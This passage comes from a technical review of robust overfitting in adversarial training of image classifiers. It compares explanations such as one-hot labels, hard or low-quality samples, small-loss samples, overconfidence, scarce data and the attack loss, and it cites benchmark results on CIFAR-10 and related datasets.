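The term 2εK remains even when the two sets of weights are almost identical, so the upper bound allows the gradient to jump after a tiny update. This does not prove that such jumps happen, but the experiments suggest that they do. Plain adversarial training fitted random labels at a budget of 1/255 but failed from 2/255 upwards. It also succeeded when training began on clean images and moved gradually to attacked ones. Attacking images before the network has learned them can therefore stop it from fitting them, although plain adversarial training did fit the true labels.

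When only some of the labels were wrong, test accuracy peaked before the network fitted those labels, and the generalisation gap grew as the share of wrong labels increased. In adversarial training, robust accuracy follows a similar curve even when every label is correct, which led Dong, Xu and colleagues to propose that correct labels can act like noise in this setting.

### One-hot labels on perturbed images

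A one-hot label gives the true class probability 1 and every other class probability 0. This label can be correct for the original image but a bad training target for the attacked copy.

A small calculation, not from their paper, illustrates this. Two equally common classes lie on a line, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. For two samples from class +1, the table gives the probability that an input at the sample's perturbed position belongs to that class.

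| Original position | No attack | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The one-hot target is 1 in all six cases, which is nearly right for the first sample but badly wrong for the second, and the error grows with the perturbation budget. The best possible classifier labels the second sample correctly before the attack, so a sample can have an unsuitable target without being misclassified. Cheng and colleagues soften labels in proportion to the budget for a similar reason.

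Dong, Xu and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that such targets cause robust overfitting. First, it did not occur in their runs with small budgets. Second, the same samples tend to be hard for different networks. They trained two networks from different random starting weights and ranked all training samples by their loss under attack on each. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.85, so about 92% of all pairs of samples were in the same order in both rankings. For two different architectures, the coefficient was 0.78.

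Neither finding establishes what causes the overfitting. A larger perturbation budget makes the whole task harder, so many explanations predict more overfitting. That different networks find the same images hard suggests that the difficulty lies in the images, but it does not show that their labels are unsuitable or that fitting them lowers test accuracy. Changing the labels tests the claim more directly.

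### Softer targets as a remedy

The method that Dong, Xu and colleagues propose adds temporal ensembling to adversarial training. It keeps a running average p of the model's predictions for each clean sample and penalises attacked predictions that stray from it:

$$p_i \leftarrow 0.9\,p_i + 0.1\,f_\theta(x_i), \qquad \ell = \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x_i'),y_i\big) + w\,\|f_\theta(x_i')-\hat p_i\|^2$$

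Here p̂ is p rescaled to sum to 1, and the weight w rises gradually to 30. Early in training, the network fits the easy samples with their one-hot labels. After the learning rate drops, the penalty limits the network's confidence on the samples it had predicted with low confidence.

They compared this with four other remedies on a ResNet-18. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class by the same amount for every sample. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces each label with the model's running prediction. A third method trains on the softened predictions of other networks and averages the model's weights over training. Co-teaching keeps one-hot labels and trains two networks that filter out suspect samples for each other. The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10, with the best checkpoint chosen on test data.

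| Method | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 84.82 | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 85.16 | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 82.22 | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Self-adaptive training | 81.86 | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 85.26 | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.79 | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

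Label smoothing removed only about a fifth of the fall in robust accuracy, while the three methods with a separate soft target for each sample removed more than four fifths, as one would expect if one-hot labels suit most samples and fail for some. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate targets, because a running average also makes the targets steadier from one epoch to the next, and averaging the weights reduces robust overfitting by itself. Dong, Xu and colleagues describe their method as the most robust of the group, but at the last checkpoint self-adaptive training and distillation had slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack.

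These methods have no consistent effect on clean accuracy. Temporal ensembling lowered it by two points when added to plain adversarial training and raised it by 1.5 points when added to TRADES. So although soft targets are a good remedy for robust overfitting, their effects explain little of the loss of clean accuracy that concerns Altinisik and colleagues.

### Training on the easiest and hardest images

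Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, changed the training samples instead of the labels. They averaged each sample's loss under attack over all epochs, then scored the sample by the share of samples with a higher average loss, counting ties as half. Scores range from close to 0 for the hardest samples to close to 1 for the easiest. Many of the hardest images are ambiguous, and some have wrong labels.

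They then trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time, with 1,000 from each class and a budget of 8/255. With PGD attacks, the three runs ended very differently:

- On the easiest images, robust test accuracy did not decline during training.
- On randomly chosen images, it declined late in training, as it does on the full dataset.
- On the hardest images, it never rose clearly above 10%, the level of random guessing, even with other optimisers.

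Standard training and FGSM training did not overfit severely on any of the three sets, and both learned something useful even from the hardest images. With PGD, the late decline on the random and hardest sets worsened as the budget increased.

The run on the hardest images is weak evidence about ordinary training, which mixes them with thousands of clear ones. Comparing the easiest images with the random ones is more informative, because the two sets are the same size and only the random one produced robust overfitting. Liu and colleagues also trained on progressively larger sets, adding the easiest remaining images first. The best checkpoint improved as the set grew, but the last checkpoint did not always improve. Hard samples therefore help for part of the training run and do harm later.

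Training on the full dataset gave similar results. The loss on the easiest tenth of the samples fell first. Late in training, the loss on harder groups fell fastest while robust test error rose. The learning rate had also dropped by then, so the timing does not establish what caused the rise in error.

Several methods that reduce robust overfitting give hard samples smaller perturbation budgets or lower weights. When Liu and colleagues ran IAAT for 200 epochs, its robust test accuracy declined little, and the budgets it chose had a correlation of 0.84 with their score, so hard samples got small budgets. Self-adaptive training gave the hardest tenth of the samples an average weight of about 0.4, against nearly 1 for the easiest tenth. GAIRAT gives hard samples more weight, and Liu and colleagues cite its failure under stronger attacks as support for their view.

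They also tested the idea on a fast training method that reuses each sample's perturbation from the previous epoch. Giving hard samples less weight raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.48% to 46.15%, while softer targets based on the model's own predictions raised it to 51.17%. The much larger gain from softer targets suggests that how confident the model is trained to be matters more than how much weight hard samples get.

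This view also supports the loss term in TRADES and MART that pulls the prediction on an attacked sample towards the prediction on the clean one. Altinisik and colleagues criticise this term for reinforcing mistakes. According to Liu and colleagues, the clean prediction is an easier target than the true label for a hard sample, because the network usually misclassifies both the clean and the attacked version. They fine-tuned a robust model on extra images for five epochs, using this term and lower weights for hard samples. It reached 56.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 55.49% for plain adversarial training.

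### Why fitting hard samples could reduce robustness

Liu and colleagues prove two results about hard samples. The first concerns logistic regression with two classes and more input dimensions than training samples. The samples come from several groups, and in group k the two classes are centred at r<sub>k</sub>η and −r<sub>k</sub>η, where η is a direction of length 1. A small r<sub>k</sub> means that the classes lie close together and are hard to separate. A model trained only on group l has a robust test error of

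$$R = \sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of test samples in group k and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The function g measures how closely the learned weights line up with η. It increases with r<sub>l</sub>, so easier training samples give a better direction and a lower error.

As an invented example, suppose all test samples have r = 3, and the alignment g is 0.5 after training on hard samples and 0.8 after training on easy ones. Without an attack, the error is 6.7% after training on hard samples and 0.8% after training on easy ones. An attack with ε = 1 raises these errors to 30.9% and 8.1%. The gap widens from about 6 percentage points to 23, which fits the finding that hard samples did much more harm under PGD than in standard training.

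The theorem assumes that the model can separate the training samples perfectly, even under attack, so no misclassified samples remain at the end and all the harm comes from samples that the model has fitted. But in this setting adversarial training converges to the same direction as standard training, so ε affects the result only through the attack on the test samples. The theorem explains why hard samples reduce robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, but not why robust accuracy falls during training.

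The second result comes closer. It applies to nonlinear models and gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which a model's output can change with its input. The bound rises as the labels become more ambiguous, the budget grows and the training error falls. A model that fits ambiguous samples more closely must therefore become more sensitive to small changes. Liu and colleagues estimated the constant for their trained networks at 145,000 for the easiest images, 936,000 for the random ones and 5.7 million for the hardest. The order is consistent with the theorem, but these estimates are upper limits, so they cannot confirm a lower bound.

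### Removing low-quality samples

In *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) ran the most direct test of whether hard samples cause robust overfitting. They rated each training sample by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the model labels its attacked copy correctly:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\Big|\big\{t : f_t(x+\delta)=y\big\}\Big|$$

where T is the number of epochs and f<sub>t</sub> is the model at epoch t. They call the samples with the lowest stability low-quality. This measure probably picks out much the same samples as the one based on average loss, because Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their score and a version that counts errors.

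Dong, Liu and Shang then removed samples, lowest quality first, and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting vanished after they removed about 30% of the samples for plain adversarial training and about 50% for TRADES. Removing the same number of random samples usually did not eliminate it, so a smaller dataset does not explain the effect. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint fell by less than one point when they removed up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

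Benchmark datasets contain too few wrong labels to account for these results. Dong, Liu and Shang inspected the low-quality images and found that many were hard to recognise, especially after a small perturbation. They concluded that low quality is not simply label noise.

The same samples help in standard training. When CIFAR-10 was split in half by quality, standard training on the low-quality half gave higher clean accuracy than standard training on the high-quality half. Dong, Liu and Shang also report that adversarial and standard training had similar clean accuracy when both used only high-quality samples. Part of that similarity may come from standard training doing worse without the hard samples, so it is weak evidence that those samples cause adversarial training to lose clean accuracy.

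### Confident teachers and samples the student cannot learn

In adversarial distillation, a student network learns to match the probabilities that a robust teacher network assigns. Although these probabilities are soft targets, some very robust teachers make robust overfitting worse. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* attributes this to training samples that the student cannot learn robustly. It identifies them by training 60 models of the same architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and keeping the samples that every model misclassified at its most robust checkpoint. For a ResNet-18, these were 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The number was 8,979 for a smaller network and 1,559 for a much wider one, so whether a sample can be learned robustly depends partly on the network.

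The paper proves how a few such samples can cause robust overfitting in a simplified model. Each input consists of one patch with a signal and several patches of random noise. Most samples carry a signal that the student can learn, and a few carry one that it cannot represent. Training then goes through these stages:

1. The student learns the first signal, and the samples that carry it stop driving the weight updates.
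2. The loss on the remaining samples stays high, so they dominate the updates.
3. The student can lower this loss only by memorising the noise in those samples.
4. An attacker can use the memorised noise to overpower the signal in new inputs.

With the unlearnable samples in the training set, robust test error ends at about one half or higher, even on test inputs whose signal the student has learned. Without them, it approaches zero. A confident teacher has the same effect as one-hot labels. A teacher that gives both classes a probability of one half on the unlearnable samples does not push the student steadily towards either class, and the student does not memorise the noise. The proof assumes that the student cannot detect the second signal, so it cannot show that real networks have this limitation.

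Experiments on CIFAR-10 matched the prediction. Replacing up to 20% of the learnable samples with unlearnable ones made robust overfitting worse, both in plain adversarial training and with a confident teacher, while an uncertain teacher kept robust test accuracy stable. The paper also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. It measured their uncertainty on the unlearnable samples by entropy, which runs from 0 for complete certainty to 2.30 for ten equally likely classes. Students of the teacher whose entropy was 0.06 lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy after their peak and ended at 40.7% under AutoAttack, while students of the teacher at 1.88 lost 0.5 points and ended at 50.6%. Clean accuracy differed by less than one point between the two groups.

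A teacher that is unsure about hard samples may also be less confident about everything else, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unlearnable samples. The number of unlearnable samples is also a poor predictor of how severe overfitting is. The wide network had 70% fewer of them than the ResNet-18, yet in the runs by Dong, Xu and colleagues the same two architectures lost 6.3 and 7.7 points under ten-step PGD. This is consistent with the theory, in which a few unlearnable samples are enough to start the memorisation.

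*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* argues that networks over-memorise particular training patterns in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting. The three may still have different triggers, since only catastrophic overfitting depends on single-step attacks.

### How hard samples differ from misclassified ones

Altinisik and colleagues treat misclassified samples as a class of hard samples in their own right, but the two groups come from different measurements.

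| Group | Criterion | Input | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | The current model predicts the wrong label | Clean | At one step |
| Hard (Liu and colleagues) | High average loss | Attacked | Whole run |
| Low-quality (Dong, Liu and Shang) | Seldom labelled correctly | Attacked | Whole run |
| Unlearnable (*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*) | All 60 models predict the wrong label | Probably attacked | Best checkpoint |

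In an invented example, a model trains for 200 epochs. It labels the clean version of one sample correctly from epoch 31 and the attacked version from epoch 121. The sample's learning stability is 80/200, or 0.4, which may well make it a hard sample. But it counts as misclassified only in the first 30 epochs. If the model memorises it around epoch 121, that is 90 epochs after it first labelled the clean version correctly.

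A3T would treat this sample differently from plain adversarial training only in those first 30 epochs, long before the model memorises it. This may be why A3T models still show robust overfitting.

No study here measures the overlap directly, but some figures help narrow down how large it could be. Liu and colleagues compared the difficulty ranking from standard training with the one from PGD training. A sample's position differed by 17 percentile points on average, compared with 9 between two PGD runs and about 33 for two unrelated rankings. Difficulty on clean images and difficulty under attack are therefore related but far from identical.

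The sizes of the groups also suggest that, by the time robust overfitting sets in, the model labels the clean versions of most hard samples correctly. Dong, Liu and Shang had to remove about 15,000 images to eliminate robust overfitting in plain adversarial training. Wang and colleagues' network misclassified about 6,500 clean training images, which could make up at most 43% of a group that size. Singla and colleagues' ReLU network misclassified only about 500 at the end of training, or at most 4%. These figures come from different networks, so the comparison is rough.

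## The claim that easily fitted samples, scarce data or the loss function are the cause

In the explanations so far, overfitting comes from difficult samples, which the model mislabels or memorises late in training. Other researchers attribute it to the samples that the network fits most easily, the size of the training set, or the loss that guides the attack, and they give misclassified samples only a small role.

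### Samples with a small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, started from the fact that strong attacks cause robust overfitting but weak ones don't. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with attack budgets from 0 to 10 (out of 255) and sorted the attacked training samples by their loss. Most samples had a small loss under weak attacks, while under strong attacks many had a small loss and many had a large one.

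They then removed each group in turn, at a budget of 8:

- Removing large-loss samples shortly before robust overfitting normally begins (for example at epoch 100) made the training data look more like those of a weak attack, but robust overfitting remained.
- Removing small-loss samples from the start of training eliminated it.

Some samples had a small loss before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, while others reached one only afterwards. The later group caused most of the harm. Yu and colleagues suggest that as the network becomes more robust, the attack on these samples becomes too weak to be useful, and fitting them then reduces robustness.

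Yu and colleagues contrast this with the view of Dong, Xu and colleagues that large-loss samples are the cause. The first test also conflicts with the results of Dong, Liu and Shang, who eliminated robust overfitting by removing hard samples. Timing may explain the difference, because Dong, Liu and Shang removed their samples before training began, whereas Yu and colleagues' network had already trained on the large-loss samples for half the run. The finding about the later group is easier to reconcile with memorisation, because an image that the network memorises after epoch 100 has a large loss for the first half of the run and a small loss afterwards.

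Removing samples shrinks the training set, so Yu and colleagues proposed minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), which keeps every sample but raises the loss of those below a threshold ℓ<sub>min</sub>. They built two versions. Loss scaling multiplies a small loss by a coefficient that brings it up to the threshold:

$$\ell_i^{S} = \frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_i}\cdot \ell_i = \ell_{\min}$$

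With a threshold of 1.5, a sample with a loss of 0.1 gets a coefficient of 15, which has the same effect as multiplying its learning rate by 15. The other version, weight perturbation, temporarily shifts the network's weights in the direction that most raises the total loss of the small-loss samples, then computes their training loss with the shifted weights.

The table gives robust accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255.

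| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD, best / last | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, best / last | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 / 44.43 | 47.99 / 42.08 | 23.61 / 18.41 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 / 56.87 | 28.12 / 26.93 | 13.41 / 11.35 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 / 57.65 | 50.70 / 50.32 | 25.66 / 25.28 |

Loss scaling nearly removes the late decline in robustness, but the resulting model is far less robust under AutoAttack than even the last checkpoint of plain adversarial training. Yu and colleagues attribute this low robustness to the same weakness that Hitaj and colleagues found in GAIRAT, and say they built the loss-scaling version only to test the cause of robust overfitting. Weight perturbation also removes almost all of the decline, and the resulting model remains robust under AutoAttack.

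In an ablation, lowering the loss of small-loss samples instead of raising it did not stop robust overfitting and made robust accuracy worse. Raising the threshold narrowed the gap between the best and last checkpoints, but robust accuracy fell and training sometimes collapsed when the threshold exceeded 1.5.

The chosen thresholds make "small loss" a broad category. A loss of 1.5 means that the model gives the true label a probability of 0.22 under attack. On CIFAR-100 the threshold was 4.0, a probability of 0.018, while random guessing gives 0.01. MLCAT therefore acts on nearly every sample the network has learned anything about, not just a small group of easy ones. Dropping a sample whenever its loss is below the threshold also stops training from making the model more confident about it, so the experiments may have shown that high confidence causes overfitting regardless of the sample.

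### Overconfidence on attacked inputs

*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) attributes overfitting directly to the model's confidence in its predictions. It compares the best and last checkpoints of a model adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The last checkpoint's predictions for attacked training images were concentrated on the true class. The best checkpoint's predictions were more spread out, and their patterns were more alike for training and test images.

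They measure this with adversarial certainty, the variance of the model's output scores on an attacked sample, averaged over all samples. For three classes, scores of 6, 0 and 0 have a variance of 8, while scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.67. In each training step, their method, DAC (Decrease Adversarial Certainty), first adjusts the weights to lower this variance, then attacks the adjusted model and trains on the resulting samples in the usual way.

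The table gives AutoAttack accuracies in per cent, with and without DAC.

| Data and network | Plain, best / last | Fall | With DAC, best / last | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 45.71 / 39.66 | 6.05 | 48.20 / 42.78 | 5.42 |
| CIFAR-10, wide network | 51.94 / 45.84 | 6.10 | 53.33 / 49.75 | 3.58 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 46.02 / 39.52 | 6.50 | 48.23 / 40.68 | 7.55 |
| SVHN, wide network | 49.50 / 41.71 | 7.79 | 50.42 / 42.33 | 8.09 |

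DAC raised robust accuracy at every checkpoint in the table but had a much weaker effect on robust overfitting. The late decline shrank by only 0.6 points for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and it grew on SVHN. Zhang, Backes and Zhang report that DAC consistently mitigates robust overfitting, but these AutoAttack figures do not support that claim.

Lower certainty is not always better, either. Starting from an overfitted model, they trained for one more epoch with DAC steps of different sizes. Certainty kept falling as the steps grew, but robust accuracy rose only up to a step size of 1.3 and then declined. They also prove, for a linear classifier, that one update improves robustness more when the samples are less certain. In the theorem, however, the less certain samples are also more strongly perturbed, so it cannot separate the effect of certainty from that of a stronger attack.

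Another of their experiments casts doubt on MLCAT's explanation. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an earlier method, shifts the weights to raise the loss on all samples, not only those with a small loss. On a ResNet-18, AWP raised accuracy under AutoAttack over plain adversarial training by 3.6 points at the best checkpoint and 9.1 at the last. In Yu and colleagues' runs, MLCAT with weight perturbation gained 2.7 and 8.2 points. The baselines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that singling out small-loss samples helps. AWP also lowered adversarial certainty, although it was not designed to.

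### Why robust learning may need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that a training set large enough for standard learning may be too small for robust learning.

They use a model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, whose inputs scatter around opposite centres θ and −θ. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in each of the d input dimensions. For simplicity, let every coordinate of θ be 1. One way to learn θ is to multiply each training input by its label and take the average, w. The classifier then predicts the sign of w·x. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can reduce the score for the true label to

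$$y\,(w\cdot x) - \varepsilon \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

With few samples, every coordinate of w is noisy. Positive and negative errors largely cancel in the first term but not in the second, where the absolute values add up and the attacker exploits every noisy coordinate at once.

The following figures are a new calculation for d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5.

| Training samples | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
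|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | about 80% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | about 14% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | about 0.1% |

One sample is enough to classify clean inputs, but withstanding the attack takes more than ten. The number needed under attack grows roughly with ε²σ². If the noise σ grows with the fourth root of the input dimension d, one sample is still enough for clean inputs, but the number needed under attack grows with ε²√d. Inputs with 16 times as many dimensions then require about four times as many samples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning rule can avoid this growth, apart from a logarithmic factor.

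The result explains a wide generalisation gap on attacked inputs, but it does not explain robust overfitting, because this learner computes one average and has no later epochs in which to get worse.

*Does Order Matter* approaches the gap from the training error. For squared loss, let v be the part of the error that label noise makes unavoidable, R the clean training error, and L the fastest rate at which the model's output can change. The gap under an ℓ2 attack with budget ρ is then at least

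$$v - \left(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\right)^2$$

If v = 0.25, R = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16, so a model that fits label noise must perform worse on new data than on its training data. But without an attack, the same formula gives a larger minimum gap of 0.21, so it does not explain why adversarial training should have the wider gap.

### Synthetic images and larger networks

Image generators can now supply more extra training data than photographs could. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in 2026, a very large network called WideResNet-94-16, was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. It reaches 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Rice and colleagues' early-stopped model reached 53.42% under the same attack.

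Adding an operation called MeanSparse to the same network after training raises its AutoAttack score to 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the resulting model as the most robust. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The unmodified network therefore has the best result under the strongest known attack on each model, at 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. CIFAR-100 remains much harder. The top entry there used 50 million synthetic images, and RobustBench lists its best known robust accuracy as 42.66%.

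A leaderboard lists one checkpoint per model, so these scores cannot show whether robust overfitting caused a late decline in robust accuracy. Training on 300 million synthetic images may reduce this overfitting, because the network has fewer chances to memorise any one image. A usual CIFAR-10 run of 200 epochs presents the network with 10 million images, counting repeats, so showing it each synthetic image just once would take as many presentations as 30 such runs.

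Using a larger network does not by itself remove the decline. In Yu and colleagues' plain adversarial training runs, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.9 points with a ResNet-18 and by 6.0 with a wide network. The corresponding falls were 4.7 and 5.6 points on SVHN, and 5.2 and 3.9 on CIFAR-100. The wide network's best robust accuracy was about three to four points higher on each dataset.

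The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. Bunzel found that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 7.6 points lower in clean accuracy than standard models of the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust averaged 93.65%, 5.85 points below the best standard model. More data and larger networks thus help with both clean and robust accuracy. The leading models use both, so one cannot tell from their scores how much each contributed.

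### The wrong loss for the attacker

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) traces robust overfitting to the attack's objective. Adversarial training is meant to reduce the number of misclassifications, but it uses cross-entropy as a substitute in both the inner maximisation and the outer minimisation.

Cross-entropy is a sound substitute for the classification error in the outer minimisation. When suitably scaled, it is never smaller than the error, so reducing it also limits the error. However, increasing it in the inner maximisation does not guarantee that the error increases.

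Suppose an attack on a ten-class model can reach one of two points. At the first, the true class has a probability of 0.11 and every other class has 0.10 or slightly less. At the second, the true class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. Cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the first, where the prediction is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at the second. The argument does not apply to binary tasks, because with two classes the loss exceeds 0.69 exactly when the prediction is wrong.

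Their remedy gives the attacker a separate objective, which is what makes the game non-zero-sum. For a wrong class j, the negative margin is the difference between two output scores:

$$M_j(x) = f_j(x) - f_y(x), \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \max_{j\neq y} M_j(x+\delta)$$

A positive margin means a wrong prediction. If the largest margin within the budget is zero or less, no adversarial example exists. BETA (Best Targeted Attack) approximates this search in three steps:

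1. For each wrong class, start from a separate perturbation.
2. Take several gradient steps that raise that class's margin, staying within the budget.
3. Keep the perturbation with the largest margin of all.

Training then lowers ordinary cross-entropy on the result. The method takes a lot of computation because each sample needs nine searches on CIFAR-10 and would need 99 on CIFAR-100. BETA works well as a test of finished models. Its robust accuracy estimates for nine leading CIFAR-10 models were within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's.

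The next table gives accuracies in per cent for ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. APGD is AutoAttack's version of PGD.

| Training method | Clean, best / last | PGD, 40 steps, best / last | APGD, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10-step PGD | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
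| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

BETA training almost eliminates the decline under PGD. Plain adversarial training lost only 1.7 points under APGD, so there was little decline to eliminate there. The PGD and APGD results are also hard to reconcile, because APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, yet the last model from plain adversarial training was more accurate under APGD than under PGD. AutoAttack results would have helped to settle the matter, but the main comparison of training methods does not include them.

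Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is caused by using the wrong attack loss and that a correct formulation is enough to remove it. That may be true, but a new attack loss is not necessary, since temporal ensembling removed most of the decline with a conventional attack by softening the training targets. Robust overfitting also does not occur with small perturbation budgets, even with the usual cross-entropy attack. At most, then, the attack loss contributes to robust overfitting along with the budget and the training targets.

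### Features shared between classes

Wei and colleagues propose an explanation for why softer targets help. Some features belong to one class, while others, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, belong to several. A wheel helps to distinguish a car from a frog or a bird, but it also raises the score for "truck". Early in training, both kinds of feature lower the loss. Later, when the remaining loss is small, the score for "truck" makes it harder to lower the loss further, because a one-hot label sets the target probability to zero for every class except "car". The network then relies less on wheels and loses information that would have protected it against attacks on new images.

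To measure this, they multiply each feature's value by its weight for the true class, which gives the feature's contribution to that class's score. They average these contributions over attacked test images of each class and compute the cosine similarity C<sub>ij</sub> between every pair of classes. Class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up the positive values:

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

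Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can range from 0 to 90. The table gives CAS and robust accuracy (in per cent) on CIFAR-10 at epoch 10, the best checkpoint and the last checkpoint.

| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 / best / last | Robust accuracy, epoch 10 / best / last |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 / 25.6 / 9.0 | 36.9 / 47.8 / 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 / 18.9 / 8.7 | 29.8 / 38.7 / 34.1 |
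| 16/255 | 14.4 / 17.5 / 8.4 | 23.8 / 31.3 / 28.1 |

CAS rises and falls with robust accuracy. Judging by the figures, very large budgets may reduce robust overfitting because the network never learns as many shared features and so has fewer to lose. Wei and colleagues found the same drop in CAS on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks, and in a vision transformer. With knowledge distillation, which softens the targets, CAS and robust accuracy hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints. After catastrophic overfitting, CAS fell to 2.1.

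Still, CAS does not determine robustness. At a budget of 8/255, the last checkpoint has a lower CAS than the model at epoch 10 but is 5.6 points more robust. CAS and robustness could also both depend on something else, such as growing confidence in one-hot labels. Forcing a network to keep its shared features without changing the labels would have been a more direct test, but Wei and colleagues did not do this.

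Their theory uses three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, and all active features have mean μ and standard deviation σ. A linear model puts weight w₁ on class-specific features and w₂ on shared ones. They prove that adversarial training sets w₂ to zero but keeps w₁ positive when the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold, and that label smoothing raises this threshold. Calculating from their loss with μ = σ = 1 gives a threshold of about 0.22, while class-specific features remain useful up to a budget of 0.5.

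They also prove that a larger w₂, up to the size of w₁, makes the true class more likely to beat any given rival under attack. At a budget of 0.3, raising w₂ from 0 to w₁ increases that probability from 65.5% to 71.4%. But for a correct prediction, the true class has to beat both rivals at once, and the probability of that falls from 65.5% to 57.4% (again a new calculation). The theorem therefore does not establish that shared features always improve robust accuracy. The model also assumes unlimited data, so its loss of shared features is not overfitting in the usual sense.

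### What these accounts predict for misclassified samples

None of these explanations gives misclassified samples a central role, but they differ in what they imply about attacking them.

| Account | Implication for misclassified samples |
|---|---|
| Small-loss samples | Harmless while their loss is large, and harmful if the network fits them closely later |
| Overconfidence | Harmful if the model is very sure of its prediction, right or wrong |
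| Scarce data | No special role, and more data should help whatever the model does with them |
| Wrong attack loss | No special role, and attacking them by the margin is acceptable |
| Shared features | No special role, except that a one-hot target discourages shared features on every sample |

Yu and colleagues' explanation supports A3T the least. A misclassified sample has a true-label probability of at most one half, so its clean loss is at least 0.69, and an exact attack on the true label can only raise that loss. Many such samples are above MLCAT's loss threshold, so MLCAT leaves their loss unchanged. A3T lowers the loss whenever its perturbation makes the true label more likely, which moves the sample towards the small-loss group that Yu and colleagues consider harmful.

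The overconfidence account is more favourable to A3T. In a linear model with two classes, confidence depends only on the distance from the decision boundary. Altinisik and colleagues prove that A3T's version of a misclassified sample is never further from the boundary than the standard attack's version, so the model's confidence is never higher. The benefit would be greatest early in training, when the model misclassifies many samples, and small by the time robust overfitting begins.

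BETA more directly tests whether attacks on misclassified samples cause robust overfitting. It looks for the largest margin even on a misclassified sample, which pushes the sample deeper into a wrong class. Altinisik and colleagues say attacks should not do this. In Robey and colleagues' runs with ten-step attacks, BETA training still had 1.7 points higher clean accuracy than plain adversarial training at the best checkpoint, and its robust accuracy under PGD fell by only 0.2 points. Attacks on misclassified samples therefore do not produce robust overfitting by themselves, although leaving those samples alone might have raised clean accuracy further.

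## Evidence from image classification

A3T is meant to raise clean accuracy with little loss of robustness. Altinisik and colleagues tested this on images with one dataset, CIFAR-10, and one network, WideResNet-34-10. The results favour A3T, but several of the comparison scores come from other papers and from models trained differently.

### Results under FGSM and PGD

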